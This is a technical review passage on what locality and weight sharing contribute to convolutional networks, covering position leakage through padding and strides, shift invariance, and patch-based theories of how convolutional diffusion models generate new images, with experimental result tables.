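The most direct comparison on real images is in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (Neyshabur, 2020). It uses a deep network with eight convolutional layers and a shallow network with one, and both also have two fully connected layers. Neither has pooling or skip connections, which would make the effect of convolution harder to isolate. Neyshabur removed weight sharing from the convolutional layers, then locality as well. The table shows test accuracy after 4,000 passes through the training data. CIFAR-100 contains small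 photographs in 100 classes, and SVHN contains house numbers photographed from the street.

| Network | Weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, convolutional | 1.45 million | 89.8% | 62.3% | 95.9% |
| Deep, locally connected | 3.42 million | 86.1% | 55.7% | 95.9% |
| Deep, fully connected | 256 million | 63.6% | 35.5% | 91.0% |
| Shallow, convolutional | 138 million | 87.1% | 62.5% | 93.4% |
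| Shallow, locally connected | 147 million | 85.9% | 62.0% | 94.0% |
| Shallow, fully connected | 256 million | 78.6% | 51.4% | 91.8% |

On CIFAR-10, locality added 22 points in the deep network and 7 in the shallow one, while weight sharing added about 4 and 1, respectively. On SVHN, sharing made no difference in the deep network, and the shallow network did slightly better without it.

This is the opposite of the 1989 result, where nearly all the gain came from sharing. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference, since LeCun had 320 training images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. Neyshabur also used data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images. The alterations include shifts and rotations, so over thousands of passes each position in a locally connected layer can receive patterns that originally appeared elsewhere. This provides some of what weight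 sharing would otherwise build in.

The experiment's design may also understate the value of weight sharing. After the last convolution, a fully connected layer assigns separate weights to every position, so the network has no built-in translation invariance. In the shallow network, that layer holds most of the 138 million weights, which is why sharing saves so few. The experiment did not include a network with global average pooling, which would make fuller use of the shared weights.

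Depth helped only when combined with the constraints. The deep fully connected network did worse than the shallow one on all three datasets. Long training narrowed the gap between the shallow and deep convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 4.7 points after 400 passes to 2.7 after 4,000.

### Can a network learn locality?

A fully connected network could use local filters, but ordinary training rarely finds them. Neyshabur cites experiments in which d'Ascoli and colleagues rewrote convolutional networks as fully connected ones and found that gradient descent has difficulty reaching such solutions from a random start.

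Neyshabur's remedy, β-LASSO, pushes the network to use few weights. Each training step updates the weights by gradient descent, shrinks each one by a small amount proportional to a constant $\lambda$, and then sets to zero every weight smaller in magnitude than $\beta\lambda$. For example, with $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ and $\beta = 50$, any weight between −0.0005 and 0.0005 becomes zero.

This raised the shallow fully connected network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.6% to 85.2%, less than a point below the locally connected version. The best earlier result for a fully connected network was also 78.6%, with pretraining. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 59.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 91.8% to 94.1% on SVHN, where it exceeded both the locally connected and the convolutional versions.

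After ordinary training, the filters spread over the whole image, although neighbouring weights had similar values. With β-LASSO, the non-zero weights instead clustered in small areas, within which the filters skipped some pixels, much like a dilated kernel. Neyshabur suggests that adjacent pixels are too similar to be worth including together, so a sparse sample covers a larger area with the same number of weights. The first layer had fewer non-zero weights than the locally connected network's and only slightly more than the convolutional network's.

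β-LASSO contains no information about which pixels are neighbours. Rearranging the pixels of all images in the same way would not change its accuracy, whereas it would badly hurt a convolutional network. The preference for few pixels is built in, and the preference for nearby pixels comes from the images. This also explains how the method can avoid the lower bound proved by Lahoti and colleagues. Setting individual weights to zero is not equivariant to rotation, because a rotation that mixes pixels turns a filter with few non-zero weights into one with many.

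The network still got some knowledge of images from other sources. Augmentation trained it to give a shifted photograph the same label. The sizes of its hidden layers came from a convolutional design. Another fully connected network with the same depth and number of weights, but a narrower first layer, reached only 75.1% with ordinary training. The best results also came from a stronger penalty on the layer that replaced the convolution.

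In 2022, Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt trained fully connected networks to tell apart artificial images whose statistics were the same at every position. The units developed small receptive fields that together covered the image and resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task. This did not happen with Gaussian inputs that had the same correlations between pairs of pixels. The local filters therefore depended on structure beyond pairwise correlations, such as sharp edges, which are common in natural images. The random bits of Malach and Shalev-Shwartz have no such structure, which is one reason their result may understate how well fully connected networks do on photographs.

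### Can a network learn to share weights?

Learning to share weights is harder, and Neyshabur gives a theoretical reason. The argument measures a network by the number of bits needed to describe it. If a network's description takes $|d(h)|$ bits and it trained on $m$ examples, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ its test loss exceeds its training loss by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{|d(h)| + \log(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

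A sparse network has a short description because listing its non-zero weights is enough. In a network with 256 million weights, each listed weight takes about 28 bits for its position and 16 for its value.

Sharing shortens the description only if the sharing pattern is simple. In a convolution, one short rule specifies which connections use the same weight. If connections shared weights without any pattern, the description would need an entry for each connection, and those entries could cancel out the reduction in length. Neyshabur concluded that pulling weights towards equal values would not help without some structure, and left learned sharing for later work.

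However, the formula gives only an upper limit on the gap, so unstructured sharing could still help in practice. *Weight-Sharing Regularization* (2023) tested this by adding a penalty that encourages equal weights in a fully connected network. On CIFAR-10, the network was more accurate than both an ordinary fully connected network and one trained with β-LASSO, which reached 71.4%. A small convolutional network reached 81.9% in the same setup. Some of the regularized network's filters contained similar local patterns at shifted positions, as in a convolution. The images were heavily augmented, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would learn to share weights without seeing shifted copies.

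Transformers share weights across patches without limiting each patch to interacting with its neighbours, but grouping neighbouring pixels into patches still builds in some locality. Nguyen and colleagues removed this locality in 2024 by treating every pixel as its own patch. On small images, these transformers did at least as well as those with ordinary patches, so good accuracy did not require built-in locality. Neyshabur notes that transformers can learn local patterns, but only if they receive each pixel's location as an input.

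Using single pixels as inputs takes too much computation to be practical for larger images. A 224 × 224 image has 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels but 50,176 single pixels. Self-attention compares every input with every other, so replacing patches with pixels multiplies the number of comparisons by 65,536.

### How the advantage changes with more data

The value of a built-in constraint depends partly on whether it changes how fast error falls as training data grows. Test error often follows a power law, $P^{-\beta}$, where $P$ is the number of training examples. Halving the error takes four times as many examples when $\beta$ is 0.5, but about a million times as many when $\beta$ is 0.05. Without helpful structure in the data, $\beta$ shrinks as the number of input dimensions grows, a problem called the curse of dimensionality.

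*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) analyses convolutional networks with infinitely wide layers, which makes the mathematics of training much simpler. These networks avoid the curse of dimensionality if the function to learn is local, because the exponent then depends on the size of the local area instead of the whole image. Translation invariance does not change the exponent in this analysis, so sharing can lower the error only by a constant factor. In Lahoti and colleagues' result, sharing similarly saves a factor of at most about $k$, the number of places where the signal can appear.

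This theory alone implies that locality becomes more valuable as the dataset grows, because two power laws with different exponents diverge. But the features of an infinitely wide network of this kind barely change during training, so it cannot learn locality. The β-LASSO experiments show that networks of ordinary width can, and more data gives them more opportunity to learn it. The transformers on the Pathfinder curve-tracing task needed pretraining to come close to S4, whose long kernels share weights across positions. Neyshabur's fully connected network, with 256 million weights, came close to its locally connected counterpart after 4,000 passes through the training data. The deep convolutional network, with 1.45 million weights, did better than both after 400 passes.

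## Can a network with shared weights tell where something is?

Shared weights followed by global average pooling should give a classifier the same logits wherever an object appears. In practice, the logits of most convolutional networks depend on position, because the zeros that pad each feature map mark its edges and because strides make the response depend on how an object lines up with the grid of positions the layer keeps.

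### How padding reveals position

A layer with the kernel (1, 1, 1) and one zero of padding on each side turns a row of seven pixels, all equal to 1, into 2 3 3 3 3 3 2. The end values are lower because the kernel covers a zero there. A second layer with the same kernel gives 5 8 9 9 9 8 5, and a third gives 13 22 26 27 26 22 13. The effect of the padding reaches one position further inward with each layer, and after three layers each distance from the nearest end has its own value. An asymmetric kernel can also distinguish left from right. For example, the kernel (1, 1, 0) applied to the original row gives 1 2 2 2 2 2 2, where only the left end differs.

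Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for position information in networks trained on ImageNet. They froze each network's weights and trained a single 3 × 3 layer to turn its feature maps into a picture that brightens steadily from left to right. This target was the same for every photograph, so the content of the photographs could not help.

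On new photographs, the rank correlation between the small layer's output and the target was 0.74 when the layer used features from VGG16, 0.93 with features from ResNet-152, and only 0.01 when it worked directly on the pixels. With ResNet-152, the correlation was 0.99 even on black images. In VGG16, the first block of layers alone gave 0.10 and the last alone gave 0.66, as expected if the signal spreads inward with depth.

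Two further tests point to padding as the source. Adding one zero of padding to the small layer raised its score on raw photographs from 0.01 to 0.27, and two zeros raised it to 0.40. Removing all padding from VGG16 lowered its score from 0.74 to 0.38, but this is weaker evidence, because VGG16 had learned its weights with padding and removing it disturbs everything the network computes. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), a larger study, also found that zero padding leads networks to encode position, and that this helps on some tasks and hurts on others. *Exploring Position Encoding in Diffusion U-Net for Training-free High-resolution Image Generation* (2025) reports the same signal in image generators, where it starts at the borders of the feature maps and fades towards the centre.

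### Do classifiers use position?

A classifier may carry position information without using it. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that classifiers use it when it helps them fit the training data. In their simplest test, the same image patch appeared in the top-left or bottom-right corner, and the network had to identify which. A network with one 5 × 5 kernel, followed by a ReLU and global max-pooling, did this perfectly.

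A kernel can distinguish positions by shifting its response off the edge of the map. The kernel (0, 0, 1) copies each pixel's right-hand neighbour, which shifts the row one place to the left. The row 1 0 0 0 0 becomes 0 0 0 0 0, with a maximum of 0, because the response to the bright pixel falls off the left edge. The row 0 0 0 0 1 becomes 0 0 0 1 0, with a maximum of 1.

Kayhan and van Gemert then built a task in which vertical position was a misleading clue. Each image contained a red block and a green block, and the class depended only on which block was further left. In the training images, one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement and another swapped it. The table compares four ways of handling the border, with the seven-ones example in the second and third columns.

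| Border handling | Output for seven ones | Outputs that use the first pixel | Accuracy, same positions | Accuracy, swapped positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 3 3 3 3 3 | 1 | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| One zero on each side | 2 3 3 3 3 3 2 | 2 | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Two zeros on each side (full convolution) | 1 2 3 3 3 3 3 2 1 | 3 | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Circular, with opposite ends joined | 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 | 3 | 73.7% | 73.7% |

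The networks relied on position whenever pixels near the border entered fewer outputs than pixels in the middle. This explains an apparent conflict with Islam and colleagues, who found that removing padding hides position. Without padding, no unit can detect the edge, but a kernel can still miss a pattern close to it. Full convolution uses every pixel equally often, but the edge remains visible in the feature map. In the small layer that Islam and colleagues tested, two zeros of padding amount to a full convolution, and that version recovered position best. Circular padding avoids both problems but joins opposite sides of the image, which probably blurred the difference between left and right in this task.

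The receptive field limits how far from the border these effects reach. Kayhan and van Gemert surrounded the two corner positions with a black border of increasing width. BagNet-33 could not tell the positions apart when they were far from the edge, but ResNet-18 still could with a border of 128 pixels. Every pixel in a standard 224-pixel image is within 112 pixels of an edge, so these effects can reach the whole image.

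Removing the dependence on position helped most when data was scarce. With 50 training images per ImageNet class, full convolution raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%. With the full dataset, the two versions performed about equally well, and full convolution made training 15% slower.

### Blind spots

Padding can also make a detector miss a visible object. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, investigated a detector that found a small traffic light in one frame of a road scene but missed it in the next, after the light had moved slightly up or down. A blank image should produce the same value everywhere in a feature map, but when they gave the network one, the maps contained lines parallel to the borders. These lines grew thicker and spread inward with each layer.

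In a band near the top of the image, these lines raised the score for "background" and lowered the score for "traffic light". A clearly visible light in this band scored 7%, too low to count as a detection. Moving the scene up or down made the light detectable again. When Alsallakh and colleagues padded the maps with mirrored border values instead of zeros, the scores became nearly uniform. Retraining the detector with this padding raised its average precision from 49.6% to 57.0%, where a correct detection had to overlap the true box by at least half.

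With a stride above 1, a kernel can reach the padding on one side of an image but not the other. Suppose a kernel of width 3 moves with stride 2 over four pixels with a zero at each end. It covers positions 1 to 3 and then 3 to 5, and never reaches the zero in position 6. With five pixels, it reaches both zeros. A standard 224-pixel image produces the one-sided case at all five downsampling layers of a ResNet, so the kernels cover zeros on the left and top but not on the right and bottom. Many of the learned kernels near these layers are lopsided too.

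Adding one row and one column of constant pixels, to make the images 225 pixels wide, removed most of this asymmetry and raised the accuracy of five retrained networks by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Part of the gain may come from the last feature map growing from 7 × 7 to 8 × 8. In *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues, 2025), a segmentation network gave the same label to 95.4% of pixels after a shift. A version retrained with padding that treats pixels outside the image as missing reached 98.1%, with almost the same accuracy.

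### Why a one-pixel shift can change the answer

Strides would break translation invariance even if images had no edges. In ResNet-50 the strides multiply to 32, so the architecture guarantees the same logits only for shifts by a multiple of 32 pixels in each direction, which is one in 1,024 whole-pixel shifts.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often a one-pixel shift changes a network's prediction, using 1,000 ImageNet images. When they moved the cropping window by one pixel diagonally, the top predicted class of the PyTorch version of ResNet-50 changed for 6% of images. When they shrank each photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the class changed for 20%. For the Keras library's version, the rates were 14% and 29%, respectively.

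The networks had trained on randomly cropped images, so they had seen many shifted copies. Azulay and Weiss argue that this teaches stability only for images that resemble the training set. Photographers tend to centre their subject and show it at a typical size. For example, nearly all ImageNet photographs of Tibetan terriers are close-ups of a centred face. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the predicted class of test images with very similar neighbours in the training set, but it changed the predicted class of the least typical images nearly 30% of the time.

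The underlying problem is aliasing. By the sampling theorem, samples preserve a signal only if there are at least two per cycle of its finest detail, and a stride can leave too few. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, illustrates this with the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. Max-pooling with width 2 and stride 2 gives 0 1 0 1. Shifting the row by one pixel changes the result to 1 1 1 1, so the output's average rises from 0.5 to 1.

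Zhang remedies this by taking the maximum at every position, blurring the result, and only then dropping every second value. With the blur weights (1, 2, 1)/4, the two outputs are 0.5 1 0.5 1 and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75. Both now average 0.75, so global average pooling gives the same value before and after the shift.

Blurring also works for strided convolutions. In ResNet-50, it raised how often two shifted copies of an image received the same class from 89.2% to 91.3%. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, although blurring discards information. Doubling the network's depth to 101 layers improved this consistency by only 0.6 points. Still, blurring removed only about a fifth of the disagreements.

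Azulay and Weiss explain that blurring is only a partial remedy because a ReLU can bring back the dependence on alignment that blurring removed. For example, blurring the rows 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 and 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 with the weights (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) and keeping every second value gives 0 4 4 0 and 1 6 1 0, which both add up to 8. If the next layer subtracts 5 and applies a ReLU, the first row becomes all zeros while the second keeps a 1.

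A network with no subsampling avoids the problem. On CIFAR-10, one such network was exactly invariant and about as accurate as a version with strides, but this approach requires too much computation for large images. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) reduces the computation by keeping only some grid positions, chosen based on the feature values so that a shifted image leads to the same choice. This gives perfect invariance to circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side re-enter on the other. The guarantee doesn't cover camera movement, which brings new pixels into view.

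### Giving a network its coordinates

Padding provides only an indirect signal of position, and some tasks need exact coordinates. Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018), in *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution*, gave networks a pair of coordinates and trained them to light up the matching pixel on a 64 × 64 canvas. They trained on 80% of the positions and tested on the rest. The best ordinary convolutional network reached 86% accuracy after more than an hour of training. When the test positions came from a quadrant left out of training, accuracy was close to zero.

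CoordConv adds two channels to a layer's input, one containing each position's row number and the other its column number, both scaled from −1 to 1. The kernel's weights are still the same at every position, but its inputs now differ by position. If training sets the weights on the two extra channels to zero, the layer becomes an ordinary convolution. CoordConv networks solved both versions of the task perfectly within 20 seconds of training, with about 7,500 parameters compared with about 200,000 for the ordinary convolutional networks.

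CoordConv's benefit depends on whether the task needs position. In a test of finding handwritten digits on a canvas, it improved the overlap between predicted and true boxes by 24%. It improved results in six of nine video games and slightly worsened them in one. On ImageNet, it raised ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy by 0.04 points, which was not statistically significant.

### How newer networks behave

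Newer networks change their answers less often, but they are still not invariant to small shifts. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested 1,000 ImageNet images by moving the cropping window one pixel, so that a new row or column entered the image. The last column of the table shows how often the closest match among 1,300 images of the same class, based on the network's internal representation, stayed the same after the shift.

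| Network | Accuracy | Same class after a random shift | Same class after the worst shift | Same closest match after a random shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 94.5% | 86.5% | 76.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L, a large modern convolutional network | 83.5% | 97.9% | 94.4% | 86.3% |
| DINOv2, a transformer pretrained without labels | 84.1% | 97.6% | 93.5% | 84.8% |
| AFC, a convolutional network designed to avoid aliasing | 74.9% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 96.5% |
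| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.7% | 99.5% | 98.7% | 98.0% |

Crop selection needs no retraining. A fixed rule scores every slightly smaller crop of the image, and the network classifies only the one with the highest score. A shifted image usually contains the same highest-scoring crop, so the network receives the same pixels.

Transformers have a similar weakness because cutting an image into patches is also a form of subsampling. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested a small transformer on images shifted circularly by whole pixels. The model's prediction stayed the same 83.7% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 70.4% to 50.9% under the worst shift for each image. With a version designed to avoid aliasing, the prediction stayed the same 99.2% of the time, and accuracy under the worst shifts was 69.9%. These shifts can be much larger than one pixel, so the figures are not comparable with those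 in the table.

Training a new output layer can hide the features' dependence on position. *What DINO saw* (2026) trained a linear layer to segment images from DINOv2's features, and a circular shift lowered its score only from 0.762 to 0.760. According to the paper, large training sets should average out such position effects, which matter more in fields with little labelled data, such as materials science. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) examines a related bias towards the centre of the image in CLIP models, using synthetic images that isolate the effect of an object's position.

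### Which regions gain or lose influence

Zero padding gives the middle of an image more influence than its edges. Because the kernel is symmetric, the second-layer values in the first example, 5 8 9 9 9 8 5, are also the number of paths from each pixel to the output. On a longer row with ten such layers, an end pixel has 29% as many paths as a pixel in the middle. In two dimensions, a corner pixel has 9% as many.

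Alsallakh and colleagues mapped these path counts for real architectures. Without padding, large areas of the image lost influence. With zero padding, only a margin lost influence. This margin was about twice as wide in ResNet-101 as in ResNet-50, and it took up a smaller share of larger images. When the image size made the padding uneven, the bottom and right sides lost the most. Mirrored padding that repeats the border pixels gave every pixel the same number of paths.

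These maps assume all weights are 1, and training could partly compensate for the imbalance. In the traffic-light detector it did not compensate fully, since mirrored padding made lights near the border noticeably easier to detect. The imbalance has little effect on ImageNet accuracy because, as *Corner Cases* (2025) points out, most objects are near the centre of the photograph.

Path counts cannot predict every blind spot either. The traffic-light detector was weakest in a band inside the image, though it could detect lights on either side of the band. Alsallakh and colleagues found the band's exact extent by placing a traffic light at successive locations and recording the detector's score at each.

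## What do the two constraints do to a network that generates images?

A classifier outputs a few logits, but an image generator has to produce a value for every pixel. In a convolutional generator, locality and weight sharing limit which pixels can influence one another during generation. These limits may explain why diffusion models, a widely used type of image generator, produce new images even though the perfect solution to their training objective would only reproduce the training images. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, trace the new images to the two constraints. Their theory predicts the output of small convolutional networks well, but later work suggests that much of the locality comes from the training images themselves.

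### Why a perfect diffusion model would only copy

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. Its training examples are images with noise added. For a training image $x_0$ and Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, the noisy version is

$$x = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 1 (the clean image) to 0 (pure noise). The network, called a denoiser, receives $x$ and estimates $x_0$, and training minimizes the squared error. Generation runs the other way. It begins with pure noise, moves the image a little towards the denoiser's estimate, and repeats this at lower and lower noise levels.

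For a finite training set, the denoiser with the lowest possible error has an exact formula. Many training images could have led to the same noisy image, and the best estimate is their average, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$D(x) = \sum_i w_i\,x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\|x - \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_i\|^2 / 2(1-\alpha)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\|x - \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_j\|^2 / 2(1-\alpha)\right)}$$

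At high noise levels, the weights are spread over many training images and the estimate is blurry. As the noise falls, the weights concentrate on the nearest training image. For example, if two training images are at squared distances of 10 and 12 from the noisy one, their weights are 73% and 27% when the noise variance $1-\alpha$ is 1. When the variance is 0.1, the nearer image has 99.995% of the weight. Each step also moves the noisy image closer to the favoured training image, which raises that image's weight further, so the process ends in a copy of it. A model can therefore generate new images only if its denoiser differs from the ideal one.

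### A mosaic of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli derived the best denoiser that satisfies each constraint. Each denoiser outputs a weighted average like the one above, but the constraints change what it compares.

| Constraint | What the denoiser compares | What it generates |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole noisy image with each training image | Copies of training images |
| Equivariance only | The whole noisy image with each training image in every shifted position | Training images, possibly shifted |
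| Locality only | The patch around each pixel with training patches from the same place | Mosaics of training patches, each in its original place |
| Both | The patch around each pixel with training patches from any place | Mosaics of training patches in any place |

Equivariance alone adds little novelty, because it only lets the network produce shifted copies of training images. Locality makes a larger difference. A local denoiser weights the training images separately for each pixel, using only the surrounding patch, so distant pixels can move towards different training images. Adding equivariance to locality also lets a patch from the bottom of one training image appear at the top of a generated image.

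In a network with zero padding, a patch that includes padding can match only training patches at the same distance from the same border. Kamb and Ganguli included this restriction in the version of the theory that they tested on zero-padded networks.

If the generation process converges, each pixel in the finished image provably equals the central pixel of the training patch that most closely resembles that pixel's surroundings. In the simplest case, there are two training images, one all black and one all white, and the ideal denoiser can generate only those two. But with a 3 × 3 window, the only training patches are all black or all white, so each pixel must be black or white and must match the majority of the nine pixels in its window.

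A lone white pixel on black fails this test because eight of the nine pixels in its window are black. A white square also fails because each corner pixel has only four white pixels in its window. A 4 × 4 white square without its four corners passes, as do horizontal stripes that are each at least two pixels thick. Two training images give rise to almost 4.9 million such stripe patterns on a 32 × 32 canvas with opposite edges joined.

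### How well the theory predicts trained networks

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave it and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the images they produced. They trained two networks without attention layers: an eight-layer ResNet with a theoretical receptive field of 17 × 17 pixels, and a U-Net whose field covers the whole 32 × 32 image. The theory needs a patch size for each noise level, and they chose the one that best matched the trained network. The best size was large at the start of generation and shrank to 3 × 3 in the last few steps.

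The table gives the median $r^2$ over 100 images, where 1 is a perfect match. The baseline is the ideal denoiser, which turns the same noise into a copy of a training image. MNIST contains handwritten digits, FashionMNIST pictures of clothing, and CelebA celebrity faces.

| Dataset | ResNet, theory | ResNet, copying baseline | U-Net, theory | U-Net, copying baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
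| FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

CIFAR-10 is a harder test than FashionMNIST because its images vary widely and copies match the networks' outputs poorly. Many FashionMNIST garments look alike, so even copies reach a match of 0.80 for the U-Net. The networks generated these images in 150 steps and the theory in 20. When the networks also used 20 steps, the theory matched their outputs less well, at 0.82 for the U-Net on CIFAR-10, and Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for this.

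Weight sharing has an effect beyond that of locality. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, the theory scored 0.95 with both constraints and 0.90 with locality alone. For a ResNet with circular padding on MNIST, the scores were 0.77 and 0.36. That network has no image border to indicate position, and it produced textures more often than recognizable digits.

The U-Net trained on faces was the exception. Locality alone predicted its images better than both constraints together, at 0.90 against 0.85. The U-Net's receptive field reaches the border from every pixel, so the network can determine each pixel's position, which helps with faces because eyes and mouths are always in similar places. The ResNet's 17-pixel field does not reach the border from the middle of the image. The faces it generated were less structured, and the theory with both constraints predicted them best.

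The theory also reproduces a familiar defect of generated images, the wrong number of limbs. Networks trained on FashionMNIST produced trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes, and the theory produced the same errors from the same noise. In the late stages of generation, its patches are less than about 5 pixels wide, so a region can become a trouser leg regardless of how many legs are already forming elsewhere. This explains the errors of small convolutional networks, but it may not explain similar mistakes in large modern generators, since most of those use attention.

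Self-attention breaks the theory's central assumption because it lets any pixel influence any other. Kamb and Ganguli nevertheless compared the theory with a published U-Net that has attention layers and was trained on CIFAR-10, using the patch sizes calibrated for the ResNet. The theory's images matched the network's with a median $r^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the copying baseline. In most cases the network generated a coherent object that resembled the theory's less coherent mosaic, often with a cleaner foreground and a smoother background. In others the two images looked little alike. The theory therefore roughly predicts what such a network generates, but not what makes the image coherent.

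Researchers can also use locality and equivariance to predict simpler properties of the generation process, such as how quickly distant pixels become statistically dependent on one another. Neogi and Iqbal (2026) made this prediction in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, and it held for a toy dataset and for MNIST.

### The same mechanism with discrete values

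Some diffusion models work with a fixed set of values, such as eight brightness levels, instead of continuous ones. Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, extended the theory to these models. In the first type they studied, each pixel keeps its value with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise takes a random one of the $K$ possible values. The best local and equivariant denoiser is again a weighted average over training patches. A patch's weight is proportional to $e^{-\beta d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixels in which it differs from the noisy patch and

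$$\beta = \log\left(1 + \frac{\alpha K}{1-\alpha}\right).$$

When pixels can take two values, each mismatched pixel divides a patch's weight by 3 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and by 19 at $\alpha = 0.9$. The closest patches therefore dominate as the noise falls, as in the continuous case.

Bechara and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 5,000 images and measured how often the network and the formula assigned the highest probability to the same value. On CIFAR-10 with eight brightness levels, the two agreed 92% of the time for 3 × 3 windows, 89% for 5 × 5 and 82% for 7 × 7. The decline is probably due to a shortage of examples. The training images contain about 5 million patches, compared with 134 million possible 3 × 3 patches and about $10^{44}$ possible 7 × 7 ones. Most noisy 7 × 7 patches have no close match in the training set, so the network's output for them depends on how it generalizes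 from the patches it has seen. Agreement improved with more training images.

The theory did less well on masked diffusion, in which the noise hides some pixels completely and leaves the others intact. The best local denoiser would look up training patches that match every visible pixel exactly, and would have no answer if none did. Trained networks still produce sensible answers in such cases. Bechara and colleagues modelled this by allowing inexact matches, with $\beta$ fitted to the network, which brought the formula much closer to the networks in nearly every test. Because $\beta$ has to be fitted to a network that is already trained, the formula is more a description of masked diffusion than a prediction.

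### Does locality come from the images?

Kamb and Ganguli's theory does not explain the patch sizes it needs. The U-Net's theoretical receptive field covers the whole image, so its architecture does not force it to use 3 × 3 patches at the end of generation. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024), which gives a patch-based account without equivariance, also found that the best-fitting patches shrink as the noise falls.

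Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, derive this shrinkage from the images alone. They start with the best denoiser that is a linear function of its input, known as the Wiener filter. It breaks an image into principal components, which are the independent patterns along which the training images vary. In varied photographs, the components with the most variance are broad, smooth patterns, and fine detail has little variance. The filter multiplies each component by

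$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \sigma^2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the component's variance and $\sigma^2$ is that of the noise. It therefore keeps the components that stand out from the noise and suppresses the rest.

A two-pixel image shows how this produces locality. Suppose each pixel has variance 1 and the two have a correlation of 0.9. The component they share has variance 1.9, and the difference between them has variance 0.1. With a noise variance of 1, the filter keeps 66% of the shared part and 9% of the difference, so it estimates each pixel with a weight of 0.37 on that pixel and 0.28 on its neighbour. With a noise variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the neighbour's weight would be zero at any noise level. In photographs, nearby pixels are strongly correlated and distant ones only weakly. The filter is therefore local, and it becomes more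 local as the noise falls, even though no architecture requires it to be.

Lukoianov and colleagues then measured the effective receptive fields of trained denoisers. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a transformer had similar fields, and both resembled the Wiener filter's. The transformer's layers can connect any two patches, so locality in its field must be learned. On CelebA-HQ, a set of centred faces, the fields instead extended over distant parts of the face in patterns that depended on the output pixel's position, such as a link between the two eyes.

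The most direct test used CIFAR-10 images with a faint letter W added to each in a random colour. This leaves the average image unchanged but makes all the pixels of the W vary together. A convolutional U-Net trained on these images developed a W-shaped field at low noise levels, where its field would normally be very small. The experiment shows that the data can override a convolutional network's preference for nearby pixels, but only within its theoretical field. The 17-pixel ResNet could not have linked an output pixel to parts of the W more than 8 pixels away, whatever the correlations in its training images.

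Lukoianov and colleagues also replaced Kamb and Ganguli's square patches with the pixels to which the Wiener filter gives noticeable weight, so patch sizes no longer need to be fitted to a trained network. They left out equivariance, which slowed the calculation and did not improve the match. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) later rebuilt the competing theories in a single framework and compared them with a different network. The table gives the $r^2$ on CIFAR-10 from both studies. A negative value means the prediction is worse than a uniform image of average brightness.

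| Predictor | Test by Lukoianov and colleagues | Test by Niedoba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser (copies) | −0.55 | −0.14 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's theory | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' theory | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| A second trained network | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Kamb and Ganguli's theory scores much lower here than the 0.90 to 0.95 they reported for their own networks. The three groups used different networks, sampling procedures and implementations, so only comparisons within a column mean much. In both columns, a linear filter scores higher than Kamb and Ganguli's theory, which is built from convolution's two constraints. The filter also scores higher than Lukoianov and colleagues' theory in the second column, but that order reverses when Niedoba and colleagues measure the squared error instead of $r^2$.

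The data-based theory is also not better on every dataset. On 64 × 64 pictures of animal faces, Niedoba and colleagues measured an $r^2$ of 0.38 for it, compared with 0.60 for Kamb and Ganguli's theory with locality alone and 0.68 for the Wiener filter. Their improved version gives each pixel a graded weight instead of fully including or excluding it, and it reached 0.76 on CIFAR-10. But it learns its weights from a trained network, and 0.76 is still well below the 0.93 that a second network achieves.

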